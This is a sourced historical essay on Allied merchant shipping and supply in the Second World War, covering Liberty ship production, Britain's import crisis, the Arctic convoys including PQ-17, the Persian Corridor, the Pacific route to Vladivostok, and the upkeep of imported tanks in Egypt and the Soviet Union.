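### When building overtook sinkings

The date depends on which ships one counts. Most of the dates below come from *Outline of Shipping*, a chapter of the British official war history, and the September and December dates from ww2sunkenships.ca.

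| Ships counted | When building or other gains overtook losses |
|---|---|
| American merchant fleet | May 1942 |
| All Allied ocean-going dry-cargo ships | End of July 1942 |
| American and Canadian construction against all Allied losses | September 1942 |
| All Allied tankers | Before the end of 1942 |
| British-controlled dry-cargo ships | After April 1943 |
| British-controlled tankers | July 1943 |
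| American and Canadian construction against all Allied losses since the war began | December 1943 |

Britain's dry-cargo fleet started growing about nine months later than the Allied fleet as a whole. According to Behrens's *Merchant Shipping and the Demands of War* (1955), the British-controlled dry-cargo fleet shrank by 1.36 million gross tons in 1942, while the American-controlled fleet grew by 2.66 million. Britain's worst quarter was the last, when it lost 1.33 million tons and gained less than half as much.

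British ships sailed in the most dangerous waters. In mid-1942 Britain controlled about 62 per cent of the dry-cargo tonnage outside enemy hands, but it suffered more than 72 per cent of the losses over the next six months. From January 1942 to March 1943 its own shipyards replaced little more than a quarter of its dry-cargo losses.

American entry into the war at first made British shipping problems worse. U-boats could now attack along the American coast, which had no coastal convoys and no blackout. From December 1941 to June 1942 the Allies lost over 4.5 million gross tons of ocean-going ships, including nearly 1.5 million tons of tankers. Britain lent the Americans 24 anti-submarine trawlers. It also ran its Atlantic convoys less often to free escorts for the American coast, which reduced British imports by about 30,000 tons a month.

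The U-boats had some of their greatest successes in March 1943, but by May Allied aircraft and radar had turned the campaign against them. U-boat losses rose from about 13 per cent of the boats at sea to as much as 50 per cent.

Codebreaking also reduced shipping losses. Oehlen (2025), in *Enigma*, compares U-boats before and after the Allies decoded a message giving their position, and finds that they sank about 80 per cent fewer merchant ships over the next few days. From this he estimates that decoded messages saved 421 ships between December 1942 and the end of the war, or 40 per cent of what the Allies would otherwise have lost. At the average size of ships lost in 1943, those ships would have come to about 1.9 million gross tons. The Allied surplus of new ships over losses in 1943 alone was nearly six times as large. Codebreaking saved thousands of sailors and a great deal of cargo,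 but by then the Allies would have built ships faster than they lost them even without it.

### From a British order to the Liberty ship

The United States, Britain and Canada built 61.1 million deadweight tons of merchant ships between the last quarter of 1939 and June 1945. The United States built about 50 million tons of this, Britain 8.3 million and Canada 3.6 million. American yards produced only about a million tons in 1941. At the peak in 1943, the three countries were building almost two million tons a month.

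The best-known American cargo ship, the Liberty ship, grew out of a British order. In late 1940 a British mission took the plans of a simple steam cargo ship to the United States and ordered sixty, of about 10,000 deadweight tons each. Britain paid cash, and the order helped create new shipyards in California and Maine. The US Maritime Commission adapted the British design for its own emergency programme. It replaced coal-fired boilers with oil-fired ones and most of the riveting with welding, which was faster and easier to teach to new workers. It kept the old-fashioned piston steam engine because many ordinary engineering firms could make one, and because the navy needed the available turbines and gears for warships.

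The yards saved the most time by building large sections of a ship away from the slipway, the sloping berth where workers assemble the hull. Cranes then lifted the sections into place and welders joined them. Each hull spent less time on the slipway, and many more people could work on a ship at once than could fit inside its hull. Because the ships were nearly identical, workers could repeat the same few jobs, and suppliers could make parts before a yard started the ship that would use them. The first Liberty ship took about eight months to build. By 1943 the average was about six weeks. One yard launched a ship in under five days in November 1942, but this was a publicity exercise that relied on unusually complete preparation.

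Liberty ships were slow, at about 11 knots, and some of the early welded hulls cracked. But each ship cost only about $1.8 million, according to Oehlen, and American yards built about 2,700 of them, more than half of the country's wartime merchant tonnage.

Britain could not have matched this output while also building and repairing so many warships. At the end of 1940 it planned to build just under two million deadweight tons of merchant shipping a year, and its yards had not yet reached even that rate. In a letter to Churchill in June 1943, Roosevelt described an agreement under which Britain concentrated on warships and the United States became "the merchant shipbuilder for the two of us". This was efficient, but it left Britain dependent on American decisions about who would use the new ships.

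### Why the remaining ships carried less

British dry-cargo imports fell by 27 per cent between 1940 and 1941, and much of the fall happened because each ship was making fewer voyages. The net loss of tonnage was quite small. According to *War Transport*, another chapter of the official history, Britain lost about seven million deadweight tons of ships between June 1940 and December 1941, or 36 per cent of its merchant fleet, but replaced all but about two million tons. Some of the replacements were new ships, but most were foreign, including captured German and Italian ships and vessels from occupied Denmark and France. Britain also chartered more ships from its new allies Norway, the Netherlands and Greece.

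Voyages became longer. With the Mediterranean closed to almost all merchant ships, those bound for Egypt and India had to sail round the Cape of Good Hope. Before the fall of France, a fifth of British dry-cargo imports came from Europe and North Africa. Afterwards Britain had to fetch nearly all of these goods from further away. Ships also took detours to avoid U-boats and waited in port for convoys to assemble. To recover some of this time, the government let ships of 13 knots or more sail alone from November 1940, accepting a greater risk of losing them. It lowered the limit to 12 knots the following spring.

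Repairs kept many other ships out of use. In February 1941 perhaps two million gross tons of British deep-sea dry-cargo ships were awaiting or undergoing repair. *War Transport* calculates that keeping this tonnage idle for a year would have reduced carrying capacity as much as sinking four million tons during the year. A ship sunk partway through the year would already have carried some cargo. Britain eased the crisis in its yards by postponing all but essential repairs and sending ships abroad for repair, but the total tonnage under repair did not fall.

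The ports were congested even though fewer ships were arriving. In peacetime about 60 per cent of dry-cargo imports came through ports on the south and east coasts, which were now exposed to German aircraft and torpedo boats. By the last quarter of 1940 only 18 per cent of foreign-trade cargo shipping was arriving there. Ships had to unload on the west coast, where the railways and warehouses could not clear the quays fast enough. Steel, for example, needed special wagons, and Britain imported nearly 1.25 million tons of it in the last few months of 1940, compared with about 50,000 tons a month in peacetime. Meat needed cold stores, but most of these were in London, where half of the country's meat normally arrived. The government appointed regional directors with authority over everyone in the ports, and by the spring of 1941 they had overcome the worst of the congestion with few new facilities.

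Military demands on shipping grew just as the ports improved. According to Behrens, a round voyage from Britain took 7.5 months to the Indian Ocean area by way of the Cape and 2.6 months to North America. A ship that took supplies to the Middle East could have made almost three Atlantic round trips instead. Some of these ships brought imports home, but at the height of the traffic in 1942 about half did not return to Britain between voyages. Convoys to northern Russia also took ships and escorts.

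Vehicles took up most of the space in the military cargo ships. A ship could carry only about 150 on their wheels, with much empty space around them. One type of three-ton truck took up 1,000 cubic feet assembled but 503 in the best crate in use by the end of 1942. By October the War Office was crating about 60 per cent of its vehicles, up from almost none in January. However, crated vehicles had to be reassembled on arrival, and the armies could not always wait for that.

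### The import crisis of 1942 and 1943

Weir's *German Submarine Blockade, Overseas Imports, and British Military Production* reproduces the most widely used import figures, which exclude oil and other tanker cargo.

| British dry-cargo imports, million tons | Food | Industrial materials | Total, including munitions and other goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 19.3 | 22.1 | 41.9 |
| 1941 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 30.5 |
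| 1942 | 10.6 | 11.5 | 22.9 |
| 1943 | 11.5 | 12.8 | 26.4 |
| 1944 | 11.0 | 11.8 | 25.1 |

Britain's imports in 1942 were less than 42 per cent of the pre-war average. In June that year, a committee of British officials forecast that Britain would import 33 million tons of food and raw materials between January 1942 and June 1943 but consume 41.4 million. The committee thought Britain could almost close the gap of 8.4 million tons by taking six million tons from stocks and cutting consumption by 2.5 million. Ministers thought this too dangerous. They were willing to take only four million tons from stocks and to cut consumption by less than 1.5 million, and they looked to the United States for the rest.

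The Americans had the ships but had not decided how to share them. By October 1942 the US Army and Navy controlled 5.8 million deadweight tons, about 56 per cent of the American merchant fleet. According to Behrens, they had taken virtually all the net gain from new construction since Pearl Harbor and were using most of the shipping in the Pacific, although the British and American governments had agreed to put the war in Europe first. The War Shipping Administration, the agency in charge of American merchant ships, sympathised with the British but had too few ships of its own to help much more. Even so, American ships added between 7.5 and 10 per cent to the British merchant fleet in 1942.

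In November Britain asked for enough American shipping to import 27 million tons in 1943. Roosevelt replied on 30 November with a monthly figure, which the British took as a promise. In January the War Shipping Administration told them the figure was only an estimate and might fall if American losses rose or military needs became more urgent. Meanwhile, the landings in North Africa were using more ships than planned. British imports fell to an annual rate of 18 million tons in the last quarter of 1942, and American ships brought only 366,000 tons of dry cargo in the first quarter of 1943.

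In January 1943 Churchill freed ships for imports by cutting the sailings that supplied his armies in the Middle East and India. Sailings there from Britain and North America fell from about ninety a month to at most forty, which he expected to add two million tons to imports over six months. In March Roosevelt made a firm offer to carry seven million tons to Britain during the year. In May he also offered to transfer at least fifteen ships a month to the British flag for ten months, which suited the Americans too because they were short of sailors. Imports recovered to an annual rate of over 28.5 million tons in the second quarter.

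Britain was probably not as close to disaster as its ministers believed. Officials had forecast that it would consume 27.5 million tons of imported food and materials in 1942, but it consumed 24.7 million. *Outline of Shipping* also suggests that departments may have exaggerated the minimum food stocks they needed, because each official in charge of a commodity added a safety margin. Behrens is less sure that this made much difference, and cites an estimate that the hidden reserves were at most about a million tons.

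Still, the fear was reasonable, because British officials knew that many American ships were coming but had no firm assurance of a share until March 1943. They remained cautious after the danger had passed. By the end of 1943, British stocks were 2.5 million tons higher than a year earlier, and some sugar was stored outdoors under tarpaulins. Yet early in 1944, when India's food supplies were in crisis, the War Cabinet refused to cut British imports further to send grain to India.

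### How much the lost imports reduced war production

Weir asks how British arms production could rise while imports fell sharply. He first considers what limited production, which was mainly factory capacity early in the war and labour from late 1942. Imported materials were the tightest limit only at certain times. He then compares imports of the main commodities with home production, changes in stocks and, where figures exist, actual consumption. Finally, he estimates how many extra workers Britain needed to replace the missing imports.

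Britain made up for much of the loss by importing goods in a more finished form. Between 1939 and 1942, annual imports of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, fell from 302,000 to 48,000 tons, while imports of finished aluminium rose from 58,000 to 132,000 tons. The supply of new aluminium more than doubled. Britain also imported less iron ore and more steel, and mined more ore at home. The steel available to British industry rose from 12.6 million tons in 1939 to at least 13.7 million in 1943.

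British farmers ploughed up grassland to grow wheat and potatoes, since crops feed more people per acre than livestock. Timber was harder to replace. Timber imports fell from 9.5 million tons a year before the war to 1.75 million in 1943, while home production rose only from 0.5 million to 3.75 million. Civilians got less furniture and thinner coffins, but Weir finds little effect on military uses. He estimates that all these adjustments took up only about 1 per cent of the civilian workforce, and concludes that lost imports reduced military output by a few percentage points at most.

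This is persuasive evidence that the loss of bulk did much less damage than the tonnage figures suggest. *The United Kingdom's disappearing wartime imports 1939–45* (Edgerton, 2023) also supports this conclusion. By one little-known official measure, British goods imports near the end of the war were more than twice as high as the best-known figures indicate, and higher in real terms than in the 1930s. The real value of imports could rise while dry-cargo tonnage fell because a ton of aircraft is worth far more than a ton of ore.

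The estimate of a few percentage points is less secure. The fact that Britain had more steel than in peacetime does not show how many more weapons it could have made with even more. The count of extra workers probably also misses some of the burden, since nearly everyone was already employed. A related objection, in lecture notes from the University of Warwick, is that full mobilisation left Britain less able to replace missing imports with its own products. Britain also relied more on foreign factories when it saved shipping space by importing aluminium instead of bauxite, or steel instead of ore.

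Many historians have nevertheless treated the Battle of the Atlantic as nearly decisive. Weir quotes several, including Basil Liddell-Hart, who wrote that Britain "had herself narrowly escaped defeat". Churchill called the battle "the dominating factor all through the war", since everything else depended on its outcome. These claims are partly about a different question from Weir's. Weir estimates the effect of the imports that Britain actually lost, while Churchill was thinking of what would have happened if the U-boats had closed the route. Britain could have lost little production to the actual sinkings and still have faced defeat if the route had closed.

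Weir also leaves out most of the cost of keeping the route open, including escorts and replacement ships. The United States spent $40 billion on ships of all kinds, warships included, or 22 per cent of its munitions production.

Any judgment of how close Britain came to defeat depends largely on what would have happened without American shipyards. At the 1942 loss rate, with British yards replacing only about a quarter of the losses, the British dry-cargo fleet would have shrunk by nearly a fifth in a year. That probably overstates the danger. Britain had given its yards so much naval work because it expected the Americans to build the cargo ships, and it might otherwise have built more of them itself.

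## Getting supplies into the Soviet Union: the Arctic, Persian and Pacific routes

Supplies for the Soviet Union had even further to travel than supplies for Britain, and Germany had closed the Baltic and the Mediterranean to Allied cargo ships. That left three routes. Ships could sail round northern Norway to the Arctic ports of Murmansk and Archangel. They could go round Africa to the Persian Gulf, where trains and trucks took the cargo across Iran. Or they could cross the Pacific to Vladivostok, at the far end of the Trans-Siberian Railway.

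| | Arctic | Persian Gulf | Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Shortest, and ended close to the front | About 12,000 nautical miles from New York, then across Iran | About 4,500 nautical miles, then 9,300 km by rail |
| Monthly capacity in 1941, by Soviet estimates | 300,000 tons at Archangel | 60,000 tons | 140,000 tons at Vladivostok |
| Main risks | German attack, ice | Congestion | Japanese interference, ice, storms |
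| Began to carry large tonnages | Spring 1942 | Mid-1943 | 1943 |
| Share of wartime tonnage | 23% | 24% | 47% |

The shares come from Harrison. The other 6 per cent went to Siberia's Arctic coast or, at the very end, through the Black Sea. *The Trans-Pacific Lend-Lease Shuttle to the Russian Far East 1941-46* (Drent, 2017) puts the total at 17.5 million long tons.

The Soviet capacity estimates were too high. British and American technicians thought Archangel could unload 90,000 tons a month and Murmansk about the same. In October 1941 the Iranian railway could carry only 6,000 tons of Soviet supplies a month, barely one shipload.

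### The Arctic in ice and daylight

The Allies used the Arctic route first because it needed the least preparation. Murmansk and Archangel already had berths and railways leading towards the front, and the Soviet government wanted its supplies sent that way. The first British convoy arrived on 31 August 1941, ten weeks after the German invasion. By the end of March 1942, 110 ships had sailed and the Germans had sunk only one.

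The danger of the Arctic voyage varied with the season. In winter the polar ice spread south and pushed convoys closer to the German airfields in Norway, but almost constant darkness hid them. Archangel froze, while Murmansk stayed open. In summer the ice retreated and ships could keep further from Norway, but the sun did not set at Murmansk between 22 May and 22 July, so aircraft could attack at any hour. Late spring and early summer were the most dangerous time, because the days were already long and the ice had not yet retreated.

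In February 1942 Hitler began moving warships and aircraft to Norway. The German air force there grew from 152 front-line aircraft in January to 221 in March. In May, 57 merchant ships left Iceland for Russia in two convoys, and the Germans sank nine of them despite a heavy escort.

### The destruction of PQ-17

The next convoy, PQ-17, left Iceland on 27 June. By Coakley's count it had 33 merchant ships, 22 of them American. Destroyers and smaller warships stayed close to it, four cruisers sailed nearby, and British and American battleships followed at a distance.

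The battleships were there because of the *Tirpitz*, Germany's largest warship, which could have destroyed the convoy and its close escort. At the start of July it moved north to a fjord near the convoy's path. On the evening of 4 July Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, had to judge from London whether it had put to sea. His intelligence staff thought it had not, since they had decoded none of the messages they would have expected if it had sailed, but they could not be certain. Pound reckoned the *Tirpitz* could reach the convoy early the next morning, when the Allied battleships would be too far away to help.

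German aircraft had knocked out three merchant ships by then, but the rest were still in formation. Between 9.11 and 9.36 that evening London sent three signals:

1. The cruisers were to withdraw westward at high speed.
2. The merchant ships were to disperse and make for Russian ports.
3. The convoy was to scatter.

The commanders at sea took this to mean that the *Tirpitz* was about to appear. Expecting a battle, they took the convoy's destroyers away with the cruisers, and the merchant ships went on separately with little protection.

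The *Tirpitz* was still at anchor. It sailed the next day but turned back within hours because German aircraft and U-boats were already sinking the scattered ships. The convoy lost 22 of its 33 merchant ships, along with about 430 tanks, 210 aircraft, 3,350 vehicles and nearly 100,000 tons of other cargo. Under the First Protocol, Britain and the United States had promised a combined 500 tanks a month.

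Scattering the convoy made sense against a battleship, which could chase only a few ships at once, but it was the worst formation against aircraft and submarines, which depended on finding ships without escorts. Pound gave up protection against the aircraft and submarines that were already attacking to reduce the harm from a battleship that might not come.

### Stalin's reply and the suspensions

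On 17 July Churchill told Stalin that Britain was suspending the Arctic convoys, because to continue "would only involve dead loss to the common cause". Stalin replied on 23 July that his naval experts found the British reasons unconvincing. He said that nobody could carry out a large task in war without risk or losses, and that the Soviet Union was suffering far greater losses. He had not expected Britain to stop supplies when the front most needed them, and he would not accept a delay of the second front in Europe until 1943.

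Stalin had a point about risk, since the Red Army was losing far more men every week than the convoys ever did. But if convoys kept losing two-thirds of their ships, as PQ-17 had, they would have used up ships and escorts and delivered little. The British also feared that if they concentrated their fleet in the Arctic, German warships would break out into the Atlantic.

The convoys resumed in September with PQ-18. Admiral Tovey, who commanded the Royal Navy's fleet in home waters, had concluded that his battleships gave little protection beyond Bear Island, about halfway between Spitsbergen and the Norwegian mainland. He put his long-range destroyers with the convoy instead, where they could threaten a large German ship with a mass torpedo attack. A small aircraft carrier, HMS *Avenger*, provided fighters. The convoy still lost 13 of about 40 merchant ships, most of them to aircraft, but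 it stayed together and the Germans lost about 40 aircraft.

Britain could not repeat an escort on that scale while preparing to land in North Africa. Churchill and Roosevelt cancelled the October and November convoys and spent part of September discussing how to tell Stalin. In the end, there were four long gaps in the sailings.

| Gap between outward convoys | Main reasons |
|---|---|
| July to early September 1942 | Losses in PQ-17, summer daylight, ice, and warships needed for a convoy to Malta |
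| Late September to mid-December 1942 | Escorts needed for the North African landings |
| Late February to mid-November 1943 | Escorts needed in the Atlantic, German heavy ships in Norway, summer daylight |
| April to mid-August 1944 | Escorts needed for the Normandy landings, summer daylight |

No outward convoy sailed for roughly half the time between July 1942 and the end of the war in Europe.

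During the war, about 1,400 merchant ships sailed in 78 Arctic convoys, counting return voyages. The Allies lost 85 ships, or 6 per cent, and 93 per cent of the cargo sent to Russia arrived. PQ-17 and PQ-18 accounted for 35 of the lost ships, and without those two convoys the loss rate falls below 4 per cent. From December 1942 the convoys sailed mainly in the dark months, with newer merchant ships and stronger escorts. The low average therefore partly reflects decisions not to sail when the danger was greatest.

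### The occupation of Iran

British and Soviet troops invaded neutral Iran on 25 August 1941. The two governments said they were acting against German agents and technicians, whom Iran had been slow to expel. They also wanted the roads and railway from the Gulf as a supply route, and the British needed Iran's oilfields and the refinery at Abadan, one of the largest in the world. The occupation continued long after the Germans had gone, which suggests that these strategic reasons mattered more.

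Iranian forces resisted for only a few days. Iran's ruler, Reza Shah, abdicated in September in favour of his son. In a treaty of January 1942, Britain and the Soviet Union promised to respect Iran's independence and withdraw within six months of the end of the war. ibiblio's *The Middle East Theater*, a guide to the US Army's history of the campaign, calls Iran a "silent and little-consulted partner in its destiny".

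The occupation caused hardship for Iranians. Allied armies used railway wagons and trucks that could have moved grain, and their spending helped drive up prices. Weekly reports by the British military attaché in Tehran, preserved in the India Office Records' *Coll 28/97 ‘Persia. Diaries. Tehran Intelligence Summaries’*, describe food shortages and famine conditions in 1942 and 1943.

Poor harvests and hoarding also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the hunger the Allies caused. Under the rules adopted in September 1942, "essential" Iranian civilian needs came ahead of Soviet supplies on the railway. But a British general controlled freight allocation, so Iranians did not decide which of their needs were essential.

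### Ports, railway, roads and assembly plants

The route through Iran became known as the Persian Corridor. It was much safer than the Arctic route, but in 1941 cargo could get stuck at almost every stage.

Only two ports in the area were well developed. Abadan was busy with oil, and Basra, across the border in Iraq, was already overloaded with British Army cargo. The main Iranian ports, Khorramshahr and Bandar Shahpur, could each dock only one large ship at a time.

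The railway north to Tehran crossed some of the most difficult mountains in the world. It had light rails, no automatic signals and too few powerful locomotives. The British put 4,000 soldiers to work on it and planned to deliver 72,000 tons of Soviet supplies a month through their zone by the spring of 1942. In the Empire Club talk *Aid to Russia Through the Persian Gulf*, a railwayman who arrived in October 1941 recalled a similar target of 2,400 tons a day moving to Russia by the end of June 1942. The demand later rose to 12,000 tons a day. In all of August 1942 the railway carried 35,770 tons, of which only 12,440 were for the Soviet Union.

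Trucks took some of the rest over poor dirt roads. At first the United Kingdom Commercial Corporation, a company controlled by the British government, ran most of them with local drivers, but it was short of vehicles and skilled drivers. By September 1944, according to the India Office Records, trucks had carried 1.38 million metric tons of Soviet supplies through Iran. The corporation carried 45 per cent of this, the US Army 28 per cent, Soviet drivers 23 per cent and the British Army 3 per cent.

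The Soviet drivers were collecting new trucks, which also carried other supplies. The trucks arrived in crates, and workers assembled them near the ports and loaded them for the journey north. The U.S. Army's *Contracting in the Persian Corridor* says the Army hired General Motors to build and run the truck plants, and later handed them over to Iranian companies. The Army also paid boatbuilders in Kuwait to make several hundred barges for the rivers of Iraq. A plant at Abadan assembled aircraft.

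When the Arctic route first ran into trouble, in May 1942, Washington diverted ships to the Gulf before it was ready. Cargo leaving American ports for the Gulf came to 87,000 tons in May and 91,000 in June. Colonel Don Shingler, who led the American mission in Iran, warned that inland transport could clear only 78,000 tons a month even at the end of October. Washington still sent more than 60,000 tons in each of the next two months.

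Shingler also had very few people. His predecessor had asked for more than 25,000 men, but the War Department had allotted 6,950, of whom only 654 could travel before September 1942. At the start of July, about a thousand Americans were in Iran, most of them civilians.

### The American takeover

In July 1942, as Britain was deciding to suspend the Arctic convoys, Harriman proposed that the US Army run the railway in the British zone. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed within days, but it took two more months to work out what the job required. The Army's plan called for nearly 24,000 troops, 75 locomotives, 2,200 freight wagons and 7,200 large trucks.

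The plan competed for ships with preparations for invading France. The voyage to the Gulf was so long that planners estimated the ships needed for the 44 sailings to set up the new command could have made 110 sailings to Britain instead.

British planners also saw that the ports could not unload the Americans' equipment on schedule without delaying the Soviet supplies it was meant to speed up. The planners persuaded the Americans to start with five equipment ships a month instead of ten. The Combined Chiefs of Staff approved the plan on 22 September, and on 2 October Roosevelt ordered the War Department to give the plan enough men, equipment and ships.

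American troops took over the work in stages between January and May 1943. Coakley gives figures for deliveries to the Soviet Union by all means of transport and for the railway's total traffic, which included British military and Iranian civilian goods.

| Month | Who ran the railway and ports | Delivered to the Soviet Union, long tons | Total railway traffic, long tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1942 | British | | 36,000 |
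| September 1942 | British | 40,000 | |
| January 1943 | Takeover beginning | 51,000 | 52,000 |
| March 1943 | Takeover under way | | 65,000 |
| April 1943 | Takeover nearly complete | 101,000 | |
| September 1943 | Americans | 199,000 | |
| October 1943 | Americans | | 175,000 |
| July 1944 (peak) | Americans | 282,000 | |

Deliveries through Persia almost quadrupled between January and September 1943, probably due more to extra resources than to better management. The British had known since 1941 what the railway needed, but they had armies to supply from Egypt to India and never had enough locomotives or men. Churchill admitted to Roosevelt that Britain could not find the resources without American help.

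The corridor reached its target of 200,000 tons a month in September 1943, more than two years after the invasion of Iran. This was three months later than Shingler had forecast and about half a year later than Harriman had hoped. From October the corridor could carry more than the Allies needed to send that way, and the availability of ships soon became the limit again. According to a State Department report, only five vessels sailed for the Gulf in August 1944, although the route could have taken at least 25.

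### Passing Japan under the Soviet flag

The Pacific route depended on Japan's willingness to let Soviet ships through. The two countries had signed a neutrality pact in April 1941, and both kept to it because neither wanted a second major war. After Pearl Harbor, American and British ships could not enter Japanese-controlled waters, but Japan continued to let Soviet ships pass despite German protests, even when the ships were American-built and carrying American cargo.

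Soviet ships on the Pacific route did not carry weapons, because Japan might have treated arms shipments as an unfriendly act. They carried food, fuel, metals, machinery and, from mid-1943, well over a thousand locomotives. Japanese patrols challenged the ships 178 times and detained some of them for months. One captain reported that a boarding party had pushed long rods into his cargo of grain, apparently looking for weapons. The Soviet government insisted that it was simply buying goods to replace what the German invasion had destroyed.

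Drent found from American and Canadian naval records that, despite the ban on weapons, Soviet ships carried tanks, shells and anti-aircraft guns from August 1943. At first they went through the Strait of Tartary, between the Russian mainland and the island of Sakhalin, where they were safe from Japanese patrols. But the channel was about 20 feet deep and navigable only from June to October. As Japan grew weaker, ships with military vehicles on deck also began to use La Perouse Strait, which ran between Japanese-held islands.

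At first, the main limit on the Pacific route was the number of Soviet ships. The Soviet Far Eastern shipping company had 85 vessels in June 1941. In the summer of 1942 the Americans hesitated to give it many more, because they would lose control of the ships during a general shortage. Vladivostok was also thousands of miles from the Caucasus, where the Soviet Union most needed weapons. In October, to make better use of the route, Stalin offered to accept fewer weapons of some kinds in return for more fighters, trucks, aluminium, explosives and grain, and asked for twenty to thirty ships to bring supplies to Vladivostok.

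The United States transferred 34 old freighters and tankers in the second half of 1942 and began adding new Liberty ships early in 1943. It eventually provided 117 ships, which by mid-1945 were carrying three-quarters of the route's cargo. The tonnage rose from 1.89 million long tons in 1943 to 2.68 million in 1944.

Ice and storms caused more trouble than Japan did. Ice usually blocked La Perouse Strait from mid-January to late March unless an icebreaker was available. In winter many ships unloaded at Petropavlovsk, on the Kamchatka peninsula, so they could return to America for another cargo. The port had a single wooden pier in 1941 and six new piers by February 1945, built partly with American cranes and bulldozers. About a third of the cargo that reached Vladivostok had first come ashore at Petropavlovsk and waited for smaller ships. At least 14 of the 38 Liberty freighters on the route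 developed hull cracks, and one broke in two.

Drent counts eighteen Soviet ships lost, eleven of them in accidents. American submarines posed the greatest military danger and torpedoed seven Soviet freighters. The ships were painted grey, often sailed in fog and carried no large identifying marks until September 1943.

Aircraft took a separate route across the North Pacific. Starting in October 1942, Soviet pilots collected 7,925 planes in Alaska and flew them to Siberia. The Soviet government would not let Americans fly them in because it did not want to provoke Japan.

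### What the extra routes were worth

Aircraft losses show how much safer the alternatives to the Arctic route were. The figures below come from the American status report in the U.S. Treasury Department's files.

| Route, October 1941 to May 1944 | Aircraft that left North America | Lost on the way | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By ship to the Arctic ports | 1,483 | 310 | 21% |
| By ship to the Persian Gulf | 3,941 | 236 | 6% |
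| Flown across the South Atlantic to Abadan | 1,030 | 43 | 4% |
| Flown from Alaska to Siberia | 3,975 | Not counted after handover in Alaska | |

Some aircraft were still at sea, so the loss rate for ships to the Gulf could have risen slightly. The Alaska route also had crashes, but it lost only about 200 aircraft, or roughly 3 per cent, over the whole war.

The other routes mattered even more when the Arctic route closed. In the summer of 1942, suspending the convoys caused a crisis between the Allies, because Iran could deliver only about 40,000 tons a month and the Pacific could not carry weapons. In May 1944 no ships sailed for northern Russia, but 314,000 tons left for the Persian Gulf and 264,000 tons crossed the Pacific, together 52 per cent more than the monthly rate the Allies had promised. Neither route could have carried that much alone. Relying on the Pacific was also risky,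 since Japan could have closed it at any time.

The Allies could have opened the Persian route sooner. Coakley points out that they gave Soviet supplies and the ships to carry them almost the highest priority, but gave the Persian route, the only secure one, one of the lowest. Transport experts had predicted in September 1941 that it would eventually be the best of the three. He concludes that planners should have prepared it well in advance, because a fairly small project is easily overlooked among larger ones.

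The planners had some reason not to start a large railway project in Iran in the winter of 1941. The Arctic convoys were losing almost nothing, the Soviet government did not want to use Iran for most supplies, and Britain and the United States were short of men and ships everywhere. The project would have taken resources from armies that were already losing battles. This defence is much weaker after April 1942, when the British had to limit the Arctic convoys and Washington still sent cargo to the Gulf faster than it sent people to unload it.

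If the Persian corridor had reached 200,000 tons a month a year earlier, it could have delivered roughly a million more tons by June 1943, close to the whole shortfall under the Second Protocol. The Allies would also have had to find the ships. When the Germans surrendered at Stalingrad in early February 1943, the route was delivering about a quarter of what it would carry by September.

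## Keeping imported equipment running

A tank that reached Suez or Archangel was not yet ready to fight. Workers had to unpack or assemble it and make any changes the local army needed, and crews needed training and manuals they could read. The tank also needed suitable fuel, oil and ammunition, and spare parts from the country that had built it. British and Soviet units lost the use of many machines, often within weeks of delivery, because they lacked one of these.

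### American tanks in Egypt

IWM's catalogue entry for the British Army film *Reinforcements for Middle East* describes the first stage of getting American tanks into service at Port Tewfik, near Suez. Men of the Royal Tank Regiment unpacked Grant tanks on the barges that took them off the ship. They adjusted the tanks, filled them with petrol and oil, and drove them to the railhead.

Modification could delay the use of imported tanks. According to Rommel's Riposte's *Equipping a New Army* (2019), four convoys brought just over 300 American tanks to Egypt between July and October 1941, nearly all of them M3 Stuart light tanks. At the end of October, less than three weeks before the next British offensive, the 4th Armoured Brigade had 188, while workshops were still modifying another 90, nearly three in ten of those delivered. The workshops were not necessarily slow, since about half the tanks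 had come in the last convoy.

It was better to make changes in the American factory, as with the Grant, a version of the M3 medium tank with a larger turret that had room for a radio. Tank Archives' *American Generals in King George's Court* (2023) credits the design to L. Carr, a British engineer. Tank Archives (2023) also describes faults that appeared in use. The sights were so poor that the commander had to help aim with binoculars, and the detachable track grips soon fell off. The Grant also broke down so often that it was a common sight on the back of a tank transporter.

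Repairing tanks near the front required workshops, which competed with fighting units for men and shipping. In January 1941 London was pressing General Archibald Wavell, the British commander in the Middle East, to cut his rear services. He replied that his advances in Africa might stop for lack of transport, signals and workshops rather than fighting troops, according to a British official history on ibiblio.

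The British Army later put more effort into maintenance. Commanders' despatches in The Gazette, the British government's official journal, show that in 1942 the army was forecasting the stores it would need up to nine months ahead. By the end of February 1943, about a month after capturing Tripoli, it had a large workshop running there. The field workshops always had plenty of major replacement assemblies during the campaign that followed, according to The Gazette. Mechanics could therefore replace a whole assembly instead of repairing it on the spot.

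### British tanks in the Russian winter

The Soviet Union had less time to prepare. The first twenty British tanks reached a training school at Kazan on 28 October 1941, according to HistoryNet. Soviet crews began courses in November, while British specialists helped assemble the tanks. German forces reported meeting them in battle on 26 November.

The cold disabled some British tanks before they reached a unit. The head of the Soviet tank directorate complained that water had frozen in the engines of 58 of the 137 British tanks at Gorky, a city east of Moscow. In his letter, translated in Tank Archives' *Valentine and Matilda Delivery Quality* (2015), he blamed the suppliers. British representatives confirmed that some tanks had arrived at Archangel with water still in the cooling system. The Valentine also had a badly placed valve that made it impossible to drain all the water. All 58 tanks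 needed imported parts, and the directorate had to ask for more engines and batteries to repair 30 of them.

Some Valentines also arrived without machine guns or spare barrels, according to Tank Archives (2017). Each came with three spare track pins, which hold the links of a track together, but a tank could break four to eight in a week. The pins broke because British instructors had told crews to overtighten the tracks, so better instruction would have reduced the need for spares.

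The 23rd Tank Brigade fought with British tanks for the last two weeks of December 1941. In its report, which appears in Tank Archives' *Foreign Tanks in Winter* (2024), the brigade complained that mechanics had no manuals for the tanks and no experience of repairing them. The tanks had no heaters, so crews had to run the engines for four or five hours a day to keep them warm. A Matilda, the heavier of the two British types, used 100 to 120 litres of fuel a day this way, and the extra running wore the engines out.

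The diesel engines ran well on Soviet fuel, and the guns were reliable. The main problem with the guns was ammunition. Britain supplied only solid armour-piercing shot, which was of little use against infantry or artillery, and the brigade had no high-explosive shells. Soviet engineers therefore built a trial Valentine with a Soviet 45-mm gun.

Deep snow slowed the British tanks to 5 or 6 km/h on level ground off the roads, and the Soviet T-60 light tank could barely move. British tanks compared badly with the T-34, the best Soviet tank, but they were better than anything many Soviet units had in the winter of 1941.

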